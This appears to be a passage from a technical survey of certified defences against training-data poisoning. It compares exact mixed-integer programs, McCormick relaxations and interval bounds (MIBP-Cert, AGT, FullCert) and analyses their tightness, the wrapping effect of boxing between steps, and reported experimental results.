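The solver minimizes and then maximizes each new parameter under these constraints, so one step on a model with m parameters requires solving 2m problems. Only the objective changes from one problem to the next. One of the networks that Lorenz and colleagues tested has 20 hidden units, two outputs and 102 parameters, so each step requires solving 204 problems. They estimate that each problem has one binary variable per sample for each hidden unit and each class, or about 2,200 for a batch of 100.

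The solver finds an exact maximum by repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller cases and discarding those that can't contain it. It keeps track of the best value found so far and an upper limit that no solution can exceed, and stops when the two agree to within a small tolerance. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a sound bound, but the true maximum may be higher than the best value found.

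Solving the program would give the true range [0.8264, 1.1856] for the single update calculated four ways in the previous section, with w in [0.8, 1.2] and x in [0.9, 1.1].

The constraints on the data can express rules that an interval can't. Lorenz and colleagues used two such rules when they trained on a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had skipped questions about their mental health. They gave each possible answer to a skipped question its own binary variable and required these variables to sum to 1, so that exactly one answer is true. To model people who overstate their health, they allowed each reported value to be either correct or one grade too high.

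### Why the update belongs inside the program

When the update is one of the constraints, the solver must use the same w for the old weight and for its gradient. In the clean second step of the one-weight model, this narrows the box to the true range. If a certifier instead used the solver only to bound the gradient and then updated the box by interval subtraction, the box would still widen. Intervals already bound the gradient exactly in this step, so the solver could not tighten that bound.

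A box therefore can never narrow under any method that bounds the gradient first and subtracts it afterwards, however tight the gradient bound is. Sosnin and colleagues suggest, as future work, bounding each sample's gradient in a separate small problem, because many such problems can be solved in parallel. That would give up the advantage, because none of those problems would include the update.

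### Choosing the poisoned samples

The budget of n altered samples fits naturally into this kind of program. In AGT's version, each sample has a binary variable sᵢ that equals 1 if the adversary alters it. For labels of 0 or 1, the bounded model becomes

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ

yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ

s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ n

If sᵢ is 0, both lines force the sample to keep its original values. If sᵢ is 1, the features can shift by up to ε and the label can be 0 or 1.

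For removal, the variables enter the update instead:

θ′ = θ − α/(b − Σsᵢ) · Σ(1 − sᵢ)gᵢ

For substitution, the program includes n new samples, each with its own forward and backward pass, and more binary variables that switch on the new samples' gradients. These samples must come from a bounded domain, but training doesn't need clipping.

Each of the 2m problems uses one set of altered samples for the whole step, but that set can differ from problem to problem. In the earlier model with one weight per product category, the sample altered in each weight's problem would be the one that affects that weight. The range for each weight is exact, but the box is as large as the one from AGT's interval rule.

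### Replacing products with McCormick envelopes

Exact programs of this kind are NP-hard in general, so Sosnin and colleagues also relax them. They replace each product c = ab, where a lies in [a_L, a_U] and b in [b_L, b_U], with four linear inequalities that Garth McCormick published in 1976:

- c ≥ a_L b + b_L a − a_L b_L
- c ≥ a_U b + b_U a − a_U b_U
- c ≤ a_L b + b_U a − a_L b_U
- c ≤ a_U b + b_L a − a_U b_L

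Each inequality follows from multiplying two quantities whose signs are known. For instance, a − a_L and b − b_L are both nonnegative, so their product is too, and expanding it gives the first inequality.

For the product c = wx, with w in [0.8, 1.2] and x in [0.9, 1.1], the inequalities are

- c ≥ 0.8x + 0.9w − 0.72
- c ≥ 1.2x + 1.1w − 1.32
- c ≤ 0.8x + 1.1w − 0.88
- c ≤ 1.2x + 0.9w − 1.08

At w = x = 1, the constraints allow c to lie anywhere in [0.98, 1.02], although the true product is 1. This error of 0.02 is the maximum, and it equals the product of the two radii. The error shrinks to zero as either factor approaches one of its limits. The affine rule from the previous section allows an error of about 0.02 even at the edges of the box.

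Using the inequalities for both products in the update, wx and (wx − 1)x, gives [0.8264, 1.1856] for the new weight. This is the exact range, which neither intervals nor affine forms gave. The relaxation adds no error here because both extremes occur at corners of the box, where the inequalities are exact.

*Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) describes the envelope as the tightest possible convex relaxation of a product over a given box. That doesn't make it tight for a sum of products. Consider

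ab + ac + bc − a − b − c

with each variable in [0, 1]. Its true minimum is −1. But at a = b = c = 0.5, the inequalities allow all three products to be 0 at once, which gives −1.5. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) studies how large this kind of loss can be. Each neuron adds up many products, so the same loss can arise in training.

The envelope also covers every pair of values in the box formed by the two factors' ranges. In the small network, the second hidden unit reaches its largest activation only when the loss gradient is near its smallest magnitude, so the pairs that can occur fill only part of the box. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) replaces the box with a smaller polygon in such cases, which can tighten the relaxation.

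### Letting binary variables take fractional values

The other relaxation allows each binary variable to take any value between 0 and 1. For a ReLU, eliminating a from the inequalities leaves

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

The last of these is CROWN's upper line. The relaxation also keeps some of the link between the forward and backward passes, because a is still at least z/u. A unit at half its maximum activation must therefore have a derivative of at least 0.5, while intervals would allow 0.

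Fractional values of sᵢ let the adversary half-poison 2n samples instead of fully poisoning n. This does not change the bound if each alteration contributes independently to the average gradient, because fully poisoning the n most damaging samples is still the best choice. Fractional values can loosen the bound when the alterations interact through later products.

The two relaxations give four versions of the program. For a network with L layers of W neurons, trained for T steps with batches of B samples, on N samples with M features each, Sosnin and colleagues compare their sizes as follows:

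| Version | Binary variables | Products | Continuous variables, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIQCP | kept | exact | W²LT + WLBT + NM |
| MILP | kept | McCormick | W²LBT + NM |
| QCP | relaxed | exact | W²LT + WLBT + NM |
| LP | relaxed | McCormick | W²LBT + NM |

Only the last version, a linear program, takes polynomial time to solve. Relaxing only the binary variables leaves the products, which are still difficult. Replacing the products makes the program much larger, because each product of a weight and an activation needs its own variable for every sample. With 100 neurons per layer and batches of 100, one layer in one step has about 20,000 continuous variables in the exact version and a million in the linear program.

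All four versions need limits on the intermediate quantities before the solver can start, and Sosnin and colleagues compute these with interval arithmetic. Loose limits make the exact version slower, and in the relaxed versions they also loosen the result.

### Which losses the program can represent

The gradient of the squared error, 2(ŷ − y), is linear, so encoding it exactly requires no binary variables. An exact encoding for the hinge loss requires one binary variable per sample for each margin.

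Cross-entropy has no exact encoding because its gradient contains exponentials. Linear and quadratic constraints with binary variables can only describe shapes made of finitely many algebraic pieces, and no part of an exponential curve is algebraic. A program can instead enclose the curve between straight lines. For the sigmoid on [0, 1], Lorenz and colleagues give the lower line 0.25x + 0.48 and the upper line 0.25x + 0.5. Dividing the range into more pieces can make the enclosure as tight as desired, but it adds binary variables. Sosnin and colleagues leave relaxations of cross-entropy to future work.

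### Exact steps can still produce growing boxes

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps avoid the divergence they found with intervals, for two reasons. First, the box can now shrink, as it does in the one-weight example. Second, FullCert's convergence condition requires (θ − θ*)g to be positive, and intervals can violate it by pairing one parameter value with the gradient at another. The exact program uses the right gradient for each value, so for a convex loss the condition holds for every parameter vector in the box. With a suitable learning rate, each vector then moves closer to the optimum.

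This is correct for each vector on its own, as long as θ* is the optimum for the dataset that supplies the gradient. But MIBP-Cert passes on to the next step the smallest box around the new vectors instead of the set itself, and this box may extend further than any of them.

A quadratic loss in three parameters, with its optimum at zero, shows the effect. Let the curvature be 1 for each parameter alone and 0.9 between each pair, so raising one parameter by 1 raises its own gradient by 1 and the other two gradients by 0.9. Three strongly correlated input features could produce such a loss. With α = 0.5 and clean data, a step gives

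w₁′ = 0.5w₁ − 0.45w₂ − 0.45w₃

and the other two parameters follow the same pattern. Real training converges, because each step reduces the distance to the optimum to at most 0.95 of its previous value.

If earlier poisoning has left each parameter anywhere in [−1, 1], the largest possible w₁′ is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.4, at the corner (1, −1, −1). The exact one-step box is therefore [−1.4, 1.4] for every parameter, and it grows by a factor of 1.4 at each further step, compared with 2.4 for plain intervals.

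The corner (1, −1, −1) moves to (1.4, −0.5, −0.5). Its distance from the optimum falls from 1.73 to 1.57, as expected from the convexity argument. However, the new box also contains (1.4, −1.4, −1.4), which is 2.42 from the optimum. A training step could reach that point only from about (3.13, 0.18, 0.18), far outside the old box. The next step of the analysis still includes it as a starting point, from which w₁ moves to 1.96.

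The step turns the cube into a tilted block with 36% of its volume. The smallest box around the block is 7.6 times as large as the block, an overestimate known as wrapping. A zonotope would represent the block exactly, since the step is a fixed linear map.

The two growth factors show which error the exact program removes. Let h be a parameter's own curvature and c the total size of its curvatures with all other parameters. If all radii are equal and αh is at most 1, one step multiplies the radius by

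intervals: 1 + αh + αc

exact program: 1 − αh + αc

The solver accounts for the fact that a parameter and its own gradient move together, which changes the sign of αh. Boxing leaves αc in place, so the box shrinks only if h is larger than c, whatever the learning rate. In the linear model with 100 weights and uncorrelated features, c is zero, and the exact box shrinks by 2% per step, whereas intervals tripled. But with 100 parameters, the box grows even if the curvature between each pair is only 2% of h.

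In the FullCert paper, Lorenz and colleagues had already argued that an exact certifier converges whenever ordinary training does, provided that every parameter vector it encloses is reachable. Boxing breaks this condition by adding unreachable vectors. They report no divergence in their experiments with MIBP-Cert, but their runs on the half-moons data usually had only 5 to 10 steps (5 to 10 passes over 100 samples in batches of 100), which is too few to rule out slow growth.

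The same problem is well known outside machine learning. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, describes a digital filter whose output settles near 14, while the interval bounding it widens from 0.1 to about 117 after ten steps and 10³³ after a hundred. A process that repeats a linear map A converges if the long-run growth factor of A is below 1, but the boxes converge only if the growth factor of |A|, the matrix of absolute values, is also below 1. These two factors are 0.95 and 2.2 for the filter, and 0.95 and 1.4 for the three-parameter example.

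### Turning the box or boxing less often

Revol examines one remedy, which is to rotate the box so that its sides line up with the directions in which the map stretches or shrinks. This works perfectly when the map only stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions, as a gradient step on a quadratic loss does. In the example, a certifier could bound w₁ + w₂ + w₃, w₁ − w₂ and w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃ instead of the three parameters. Each step multiplies the first by −0.4 and the other two by 0.95, so all three bounds shrink, and the solver still solves only six problems. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to bound such combinations to get a polytope instead of a box. In a network, however, the best directions change during training, and finding them takes extra computation.

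Another remedy is to box less often. A program can include several training steps, with a copy of the parameters for each, and bound only the parameters after the last one. Revol notes that boxing every k-th step prevents divergence once k is large enough for the growth factor of |Aᵏ| to fall below 1. In the three-parameter example, this happens at k = 6. Starting from a radius of 1, the radii after twelve steps are:

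| Method | Radius after 12 steps |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 36,520 |
| Exact program, boxed after every step | 56.7 |
| Boxed every 2 steps | 2.31 |
| Boxed every 3 steps | 1.84 |
| Boxed every 4 steps | 1.25 |
| Boxed every 6 steps | 0.96 |
| Boxed once, at the end | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first extra step. The last row is also the exact range for each parameter.

Sosnin and colleagues call this approach a rolling horizon. Each program starts from an earlier box and covers a window of a fixed number of steps, or the whole run if a program that large can be solved. Longer windows also restrict the adversary, because the variables sᵢ and the budget apply to the whole window instead of to each batch, but the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps.

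### Training and testing in one program

Even a program that covers the whole run ends with a box if its purpose is to bound each parameter, and the certificate for a test sample then has to hold for every point in that box. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed this last box by adding the test samples to the program. For each test sample, a binary variable p records whether the final model predicts class 1:

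L(1 − p) ≤ z ≤ Up − τ(1 − p)

Here z is the model's output, L and U are limits on it, and τ is a small positive constant. The output z must be at least 0 if p is 1 and at most −τ if p is 0. The solver then directly maximizes the number of test errors over all permitted datasets. It could instead maximize the total training loss, to find the attack that disrupts learning the most, or the number of test samples that receive a label the attacker chose.

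The method is sound and complete because it does not over-approximate any intermediate value. Any solution the solver finds is an actual attack, and the solver's upper bound on the objective is a certificate even if the solver stops early. One small exception is that the constraint on p excludes outputs between −τ and 0, so the program leaves out any dataset that leads to such an output. Two of the paper's formulas also need correcting. With labels of 0 or 1, the gradient of the hinge loss should be −(2ỹ − 1)h, where h is the binary variable for the margin, but the paper has −2ỹh. The formula for the number of test errors counts correct predictions instead.

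Sosnin and colleagues use several techniques to speed up the solver:

- To tighten L and U, they bound the output for one artificial input that can stand for any test sample. This takes two extra problems instead of two for every test sample.
- To find strong attacks early, they swap a few poisoned and clean samples at a time and retrain the model on a graphics processor. For label flips with a budget of about four or fewer, this search can try every combination and prove the best one optimal.
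- For substitution, they keep the new samples separate from the original ones until the update. The original samples then keep their tight limits, although any of them might be replaced.

The guarantee holds under the same assumptions as AGT's, except that substituted samples must come from a bounded domain. The constraints cover ReLU networks, but every experiment uses a single linear layer, trained on 80 flowers, 100 half-moons points or 320 diabetes patients. The solver had one hour for each problem. On the half-moons data, it proved its answer optimal only for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it still produced a sound certificate, but Sosnin and colleagues could not tell whether the attack it found was the worst possible.

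## Measured tightness, guarantees and cost

The clearest comparison of the bounding methods uses a model small enough to check by brute force. In the longer AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss on 128 half-moons points. They expanded the two coordinates of each point into nine polynomial features, so the model has ten parameters. They trained for 14 steps at a learning rate of 5, making seven passes over the data in batches of 64. The adversary can flip one label, so there are only 129 possible training sets, including the clean one. Training on every set gives the true range of each parameter.

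The table shows the total width of the ten parameter intervals after training, with run times in seconds. Plain intervals gave a width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds. The other methods split the run into windows and enclosed the parameters in a box after each window.

| Steps per window | Linear program | Only binaries relaxed | Only products relaxed | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
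| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

With all 14 steps in one exact program, the width is 15.3, and plain intervals are 22 times as wide. For each end of each interval, the search found a label flip that reaches it, so no box can be smaller.

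### Boxing between steps

Making each step exact reduces the width by 141, from 339.7 to 198.5. Putting all the exact steps into one program reduces it by another 183. In this test, then, more precision was lost between the steps than within them.

A linear program over all 14 steps also has no boxes between steps, but its width is still 207.7. Either improvement alone leaves the result about 13 times too wide, while using both brings the width down to 15.3.

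Part of the second saving comes from a weaker adversary. The one-step programs allow a new flipped label in each of the 14 batches. In the 14-step program, the adversary can flip only one label for the whole run, and that label affects only seven steps because each sample appears once per pass. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of boxing.

Over the full run, relaxing the products raises the width only from 15.3 to 16.6, but relaxing the binary variables raises it to 201.9. Fractional binaries let a sample be partly inside the margin and a label be partly flipped, and these errors build up over 14 steps. Relaxing the products adds little width here because the model has one layer and its features are clean, so the weights multiply only known numbers. In a deeper network, weights multiply uncertain activations, and relaxing the products could widen the bounds much more.

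### What the solver's time buys

The optimization methods took between 30 and 31,000 times as long as intervals. Sosnin and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi and gave it up to one hour to compute each minimum or maximum.

The exact program took 54 minutes for the full run but 15 to 19 hours for the windows of three, five and seven steps. This is probably because the full run starts from known parameters, so the choice of which label to flip determines all the later values. When a window starts from a box, the solver must also search over the starting parameters.

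The time limit seems to have affected some results. With three steps per window, the exact program's width is 79.0, slightly more than the 78.2 from the version with relaxed products. This couldn't happen if the solver had finished every problem, since the relaxed version permits everything the exact one does. The seven-step windows also gave a wider result than the five-step ones. These widths are still sound bounds, but they overstate how much precision the windows themselves lose.

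Even the smallest box contains combinations of parameters that no flip produces. When Sosnin and colleagues used it to certify predictions, the certified regions stopped short of the area where the 129 decision boundaries lie, leaving a gap they describe as small.

### Exact single steps on a small network

For networks with hidden layers, the main evidence on exact steps comes from MIBP-Cert. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units and 102 parameters on 100 points from Two-Moons, another name for the half-moons data. The batch size was also 100, so each pass was a single step. The adversary could shift both coordinates of every training point by up to ε. The table shows certified accuracy on 200 test points, averaged over random seeds:

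| Method | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert certifies about ten percentage points more than FullCert and twelve more than AGT. At the smaller values of ε, it scores slightly lower than both. The largest deficit is 0.6 percentage points, or about one test point out of 200.

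MIBP-Cert's lower scores here must come from differences between the trained models, unless the solver's numerical tolerances cause them. If all three methods bounded the same training run, MIBP-Cert's box would lie inside the interval boxes, and MIBP-Cert would certify every prediction that the other two certify. Lorenz and colleagues took FullCert's numbers from its 2024 paper. They trained new models for AGT, starting from the settings in its public code and changing the network size and the adversary to match their own. They don't explain the lower scores, but differences in seeds, loss or training settings are the most likely cause. At ε = 0.0001 the adversary can do very little, so certified accuracy mostly depends on how well each model learned the task.

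They also report much steadier results across seeds, but this is harder to assess because the printed standard deviations seem to mix units. At ε = 0.01 they are 0.06 for MIBP-Cert, 0.10 for AGT and 11.20 for FullCert. The first two look like fractions and the third like percentage points. One test example counts for 0.5 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 0.06 points would mean that almost every seed gave the same result. If the first two are fractions, the standard deviations are 6, 10 and 11.2 points. MIBP-Cert would then still be the steadiest at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.0001 its standard deviation of 5 points would be the largest of the three.

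Some of the gain at ε = 0.01 may come from testing rather than training. MIBP-Cert uses the solver a second time to check whether any parameters in the final box could change a prediction. Interval methods bound each output separately and compare the bounds, so they can fail to certify a prediction that the solver would certify from the same parameter box. The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training and how much from testing.

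### Flowers, tumours and a health survey

Lorenz and colleagues also compared MIBP-Cert with FullCert on two other standard datasets, one of flower measurements (Iris) and one of breast cancer data with 30 features for each tumour.

| Data | ε | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three species | 0 | 84% | 84% |
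| | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

The Iris test sets have only 25 flowers, so each four-point gain with three species comes from a single flower. The breast cancer result is stronger evidence because it uses 100 test cases, and at ε = 0.001 MIBP-Cert loses one point of accuracy while FullCert loses twelve. Both methods also have the same accuracy without poisoning, so different training set-ups are less likely to explain the gap than on Two-Moons.

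For the health survey of older adults, the model predicts which of three categories describes how often a person visits the doctor. It is right for 56.3% of the test group if all the training answers are accurate.

| What may be wrong in the training data | Predictions that cannot change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped mental-health answers | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Skipped answers to any question | 95.8% | 53.5% |
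| Mental health overstated by one grade | 91.5% | 50.7% |

Lorenz and colleagues define certified accuracy here as the share of *certified* predictions that are correct, but the reported percentages are consistent with a share of all test samples. A tenth of the 714 responses is 71 people, and 40, 38 and 36 correct predictions out of 71 give exactly the percentages in the last column. If so, the skipped mental-health answers could change one person's prediction, and overstated mental health could change six.

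### How the cost of exact steps grows

On Two-Moons, FullCert and AGT with plain intervals each took 0.014 seconds per pass, and AGT with both CROWN and intervals took about 0.04. MIBP-Cert averaged 19 seconds per pass over the first five passes at ε = 0.0001, more than a thousand times as long as plain intervals, and it takes longer for larger shifts.

Lorenz and colleagues also timed a single pass at ε = 0.01 for networks of different sizes:

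| Layers × width | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 27 | 0.75 s |
| 2 × 10 | 52 | 1.24 s |
| 2 × 20 | 102 | 4.79 s |
| 2 × 30 | 152 | 27.7 s |
| 4 × 5 | 87 | 6.24 s |
| 6 × 5 | 147 | 22.1 s |

The time grows much faster than the number of parameters, though they conclude that the two roughly correspond. Going from 27 to 152 parameters, a factor of 5.6, multiplies the time by 37, which is closer to quadratic growth than linear. The first pass is also the easiest because the weights start out exact.

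The number of branches, the cases into which the solver splits the problem, is even more sensitive to the set-up. In the first two training steps, the solver explored:

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Batches of 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

With batches of 100, a tenfold larger shift multiplies the number of branches by about 1,500, to 174,552. That is still far below the theoretical worst case for about 2,200 binary variables, so the solver prunes most of the search. Larger batches nevertheless make exact programs much slower to solve, while they tighten interval bounds if the number of altered samples is fixed.

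### What intervals reach at larger scale

AGT with intervals typically adds less than a twofold overhead to ordinary training, according to Sosnin and colleagues. This allows it to run on datasets far beyond the reach of the exact programs. Its successes have a similar set-up, with very large batches and few passes:

| Task | What was trained | Batch size | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | a network with one hidden layer of 50 | 10,000 | 1 | about 205 |
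| MNIST digits | a linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | the last dense layer | 6,000 | 2 | about 5 |
| Steering angles | the dense layers | 10,000 | 2 | at most 8 |
| Film reviews | a network with one hidden layer of 100 | all 40,000 | 3 | 3 |

(The step counts follow from the sizes of the datasets. The count for retinal scans assumes that one pass covers the 7,754 scans of the new disease once.)

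Electricity is the exception, with about 205 steps. It is a regression task with squared error, so it avoids the loose softmax bounds, and the permitted shifts were small. The bounds still stay useful only if they widen very slowly. Growth of 1% per step multiplies a width by about 8 over 205 steps, and growth of 5% by about 22,000. With batches of 100, the same pass over the data would require around 20,000 steps.

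For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained an image classifier on healthy eyes and two diseases. They then froze its convolutional layers and trained the last dense layer to recognise a third condition, drusen, from scans that might be poisoned. Half of the 6,000 scans in each batch showed drusen. A natural threshold for a useful guarantee is the original classifier's accuracy, since a developer could skip the new data. The certified accuracy fell to that level when the adversary could mislabel about 600 samples per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans. It also fell that far when the adversary could instead shift the features of about 500 samples by just above 0.02.

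Backdoor attacks, which also alter the test image, were harder to rule out. A shift of only 0.009 at test time brought certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoning, so the limiting factor was the model's sensitivity to altered test images.

The steering model predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then adapted its dense layers to a sixth video, which had difficult lighting and possibly poisoned labels. Adaptation reduced the ordinary error on the new video. The certified error rose with the number of altered labels and was very sensitive to how much each label could change.

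In both image tasks, the guarantee did not cover the first training stage. The certificates assume that nobody poisoned the data used to build the frozen layers. This assumption removes most of the uncertain weights and avoids propagating bounds through convolutional layers with interval weights.

Certificates of stable predictions are also useful for privacy. A private classifier adds noise to its answers to hide whether any one person's data was used. The usual method sets the noise by assuming that one person could completely change any answer. If AGT proves that an answer does not change under n' arbitrary substitutions, a standard result bounds the sensitivity used to set the noise by exp(−βn'), where β can be as large as a sixth of the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the largest allowed β and n' = 50, the bound is about 0.00024, compared with a sensitivity of 1 in the usual method.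 In tests on synthetic data, retinal scans and film reviews, answers stayed almost as accurate as without noise at privacy budgets up to ten times smaller than the usual method needs.

### Ensembles certify more labels

On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with two methods from 2020. Deep Partition Aggregation, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. If the split doesn't depend on the labels, a flipped label can affect only one model. One changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so a lead of more than 2n votes guarantees that n flipped labels can't change the result. The guarantee doesn't depend on the loss or the number of training steps, because it doesn't require bounding how a flipped label changes any single model.

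Randomized smoothing by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applies only to linear models and label flips. AGT certified more than randomized smoothing when few labels were flipped, but the voting ensemble certified more than AGT at every number of flips tested.

The ensemble's advantage required 3,000 models, each trained on only about 20 labels, and about 20 hours in total. AGT took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues took the results for the other two methods from their original papers, so the underlying models also differ. The ensemble is still the better choice for a developer who cares only about certified accuracy against flipped labels and can accept the longer running time. AGT is used to assess how vulnerable an existing training procedure is without replacing it.

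AGT's result also depended on simplifying the task. Before training, Sosnin and colleagues compressed each image from 784 pixels to 32 features. This is sound because the adversary in this test can't alter the images, but it wouldn't be if the adversary could also poison the pixels.

### Results from 2026

In their February 2026 study of exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues report that earlier incomplete methods, which are faster, certified 0% of test predictions in all their settings, and they attribute this to the small number of training samples. The MIBP-Cert results on Two-Moons also used 100 training points, but they differ because an adversary's tiny shifts to the features of every point are much easier to bound than several flipped labels.

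If up to five of the 100 half-moons labels can be flipped, there are about 79 million possible training sets. Allowing a sixth flip adds over a billion more, and the solver no longer finished in time. Sosnin and colleagues argue that even the certificates from unfinished runs can't be weaker than the earlier methods' bounds, because the solver starts from the same kind of bounds.

The solver has to find strong attacks and also prove a limit on how strong any attack can be. On Iris data with up to eight arbitrary replacements, tighter limits on the intermediate values improved the certificate faster but did little to help find strong attacks. The search that swaps and retrains found strong attacks quickly, and adding it greatly reduced the time needed to prove the optimum. On the diabetes data, the exact program found an attack that a bound alone couldn't reveal. The adversary could make the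 training loss oscillate instead of settling by shifting 50 of 320 labels by up to 0.5.

In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker applied AGT's bounds to models built on much larger networks. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech from the outputs of three language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and classifiers for ImageNet photographs on top of a ResNet-18. Their bounds on the expected gap between performance on training data and on new data were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds. They were also competitive with numerical estimates that lack a guarantee. One of those estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap on half-moons data.

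These results extend the range of AGT less than one might expect from the names of the models, because the language models stay fixed and only the parameters of the classifier on top are uncertain. Even so, the bounds loosened as that classifier became deeper. The results also use a different measure, a bound on an expected gap, which doesn't show how many samples can be poisoned without changing a prediction.

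Clipping helps the method handle longer runs. In one set of half-moons experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping level of 0.1. These settings keep every parameter's radius at or below 1 even if an adversary replaces every sample. The method needs a finite bound for this case before it can compute a tighter one. Run times were constant multiples of ordinary training time.

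### Comparisons still missing

None of these experiments compares affine or polynomial forms with intervals on the same network. ZORRO's results concern linear models and uncertain records, and the AGT comparison covers only intervals and optimization. The half-moons experiment with 128 points would be a good test for a zonotope. Only labels change, so an affine form could follow the weights exactly until it can't determine whether some sample is inside the margin. Comparing the zonotope's bound with the known answer of 15.3 would then show how much the undecided samples loosen it.

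Nobody has yet measured how much boxing loosens the bounds for a network with hidden layers, either. The 14-step test and the February 2026 study both used linear models, and MIBP-Cert boxed its networks after every step. A two-step program on one of MIBP-Cert's smaller networks would give a first estimate.

MIBP-Cert's comparisons with intervals also let the adversary alter every sample, so they don't show how much an exact step gains when only n samples in a batch are poisoned, the usual case for AGT. AGT's larger case studies compare the certified results with the untampered model but not with the strongest attack anyone could find. A low certified accuracy on the retinal scans could therefore reflect either a vulnerable model or a loose bound.
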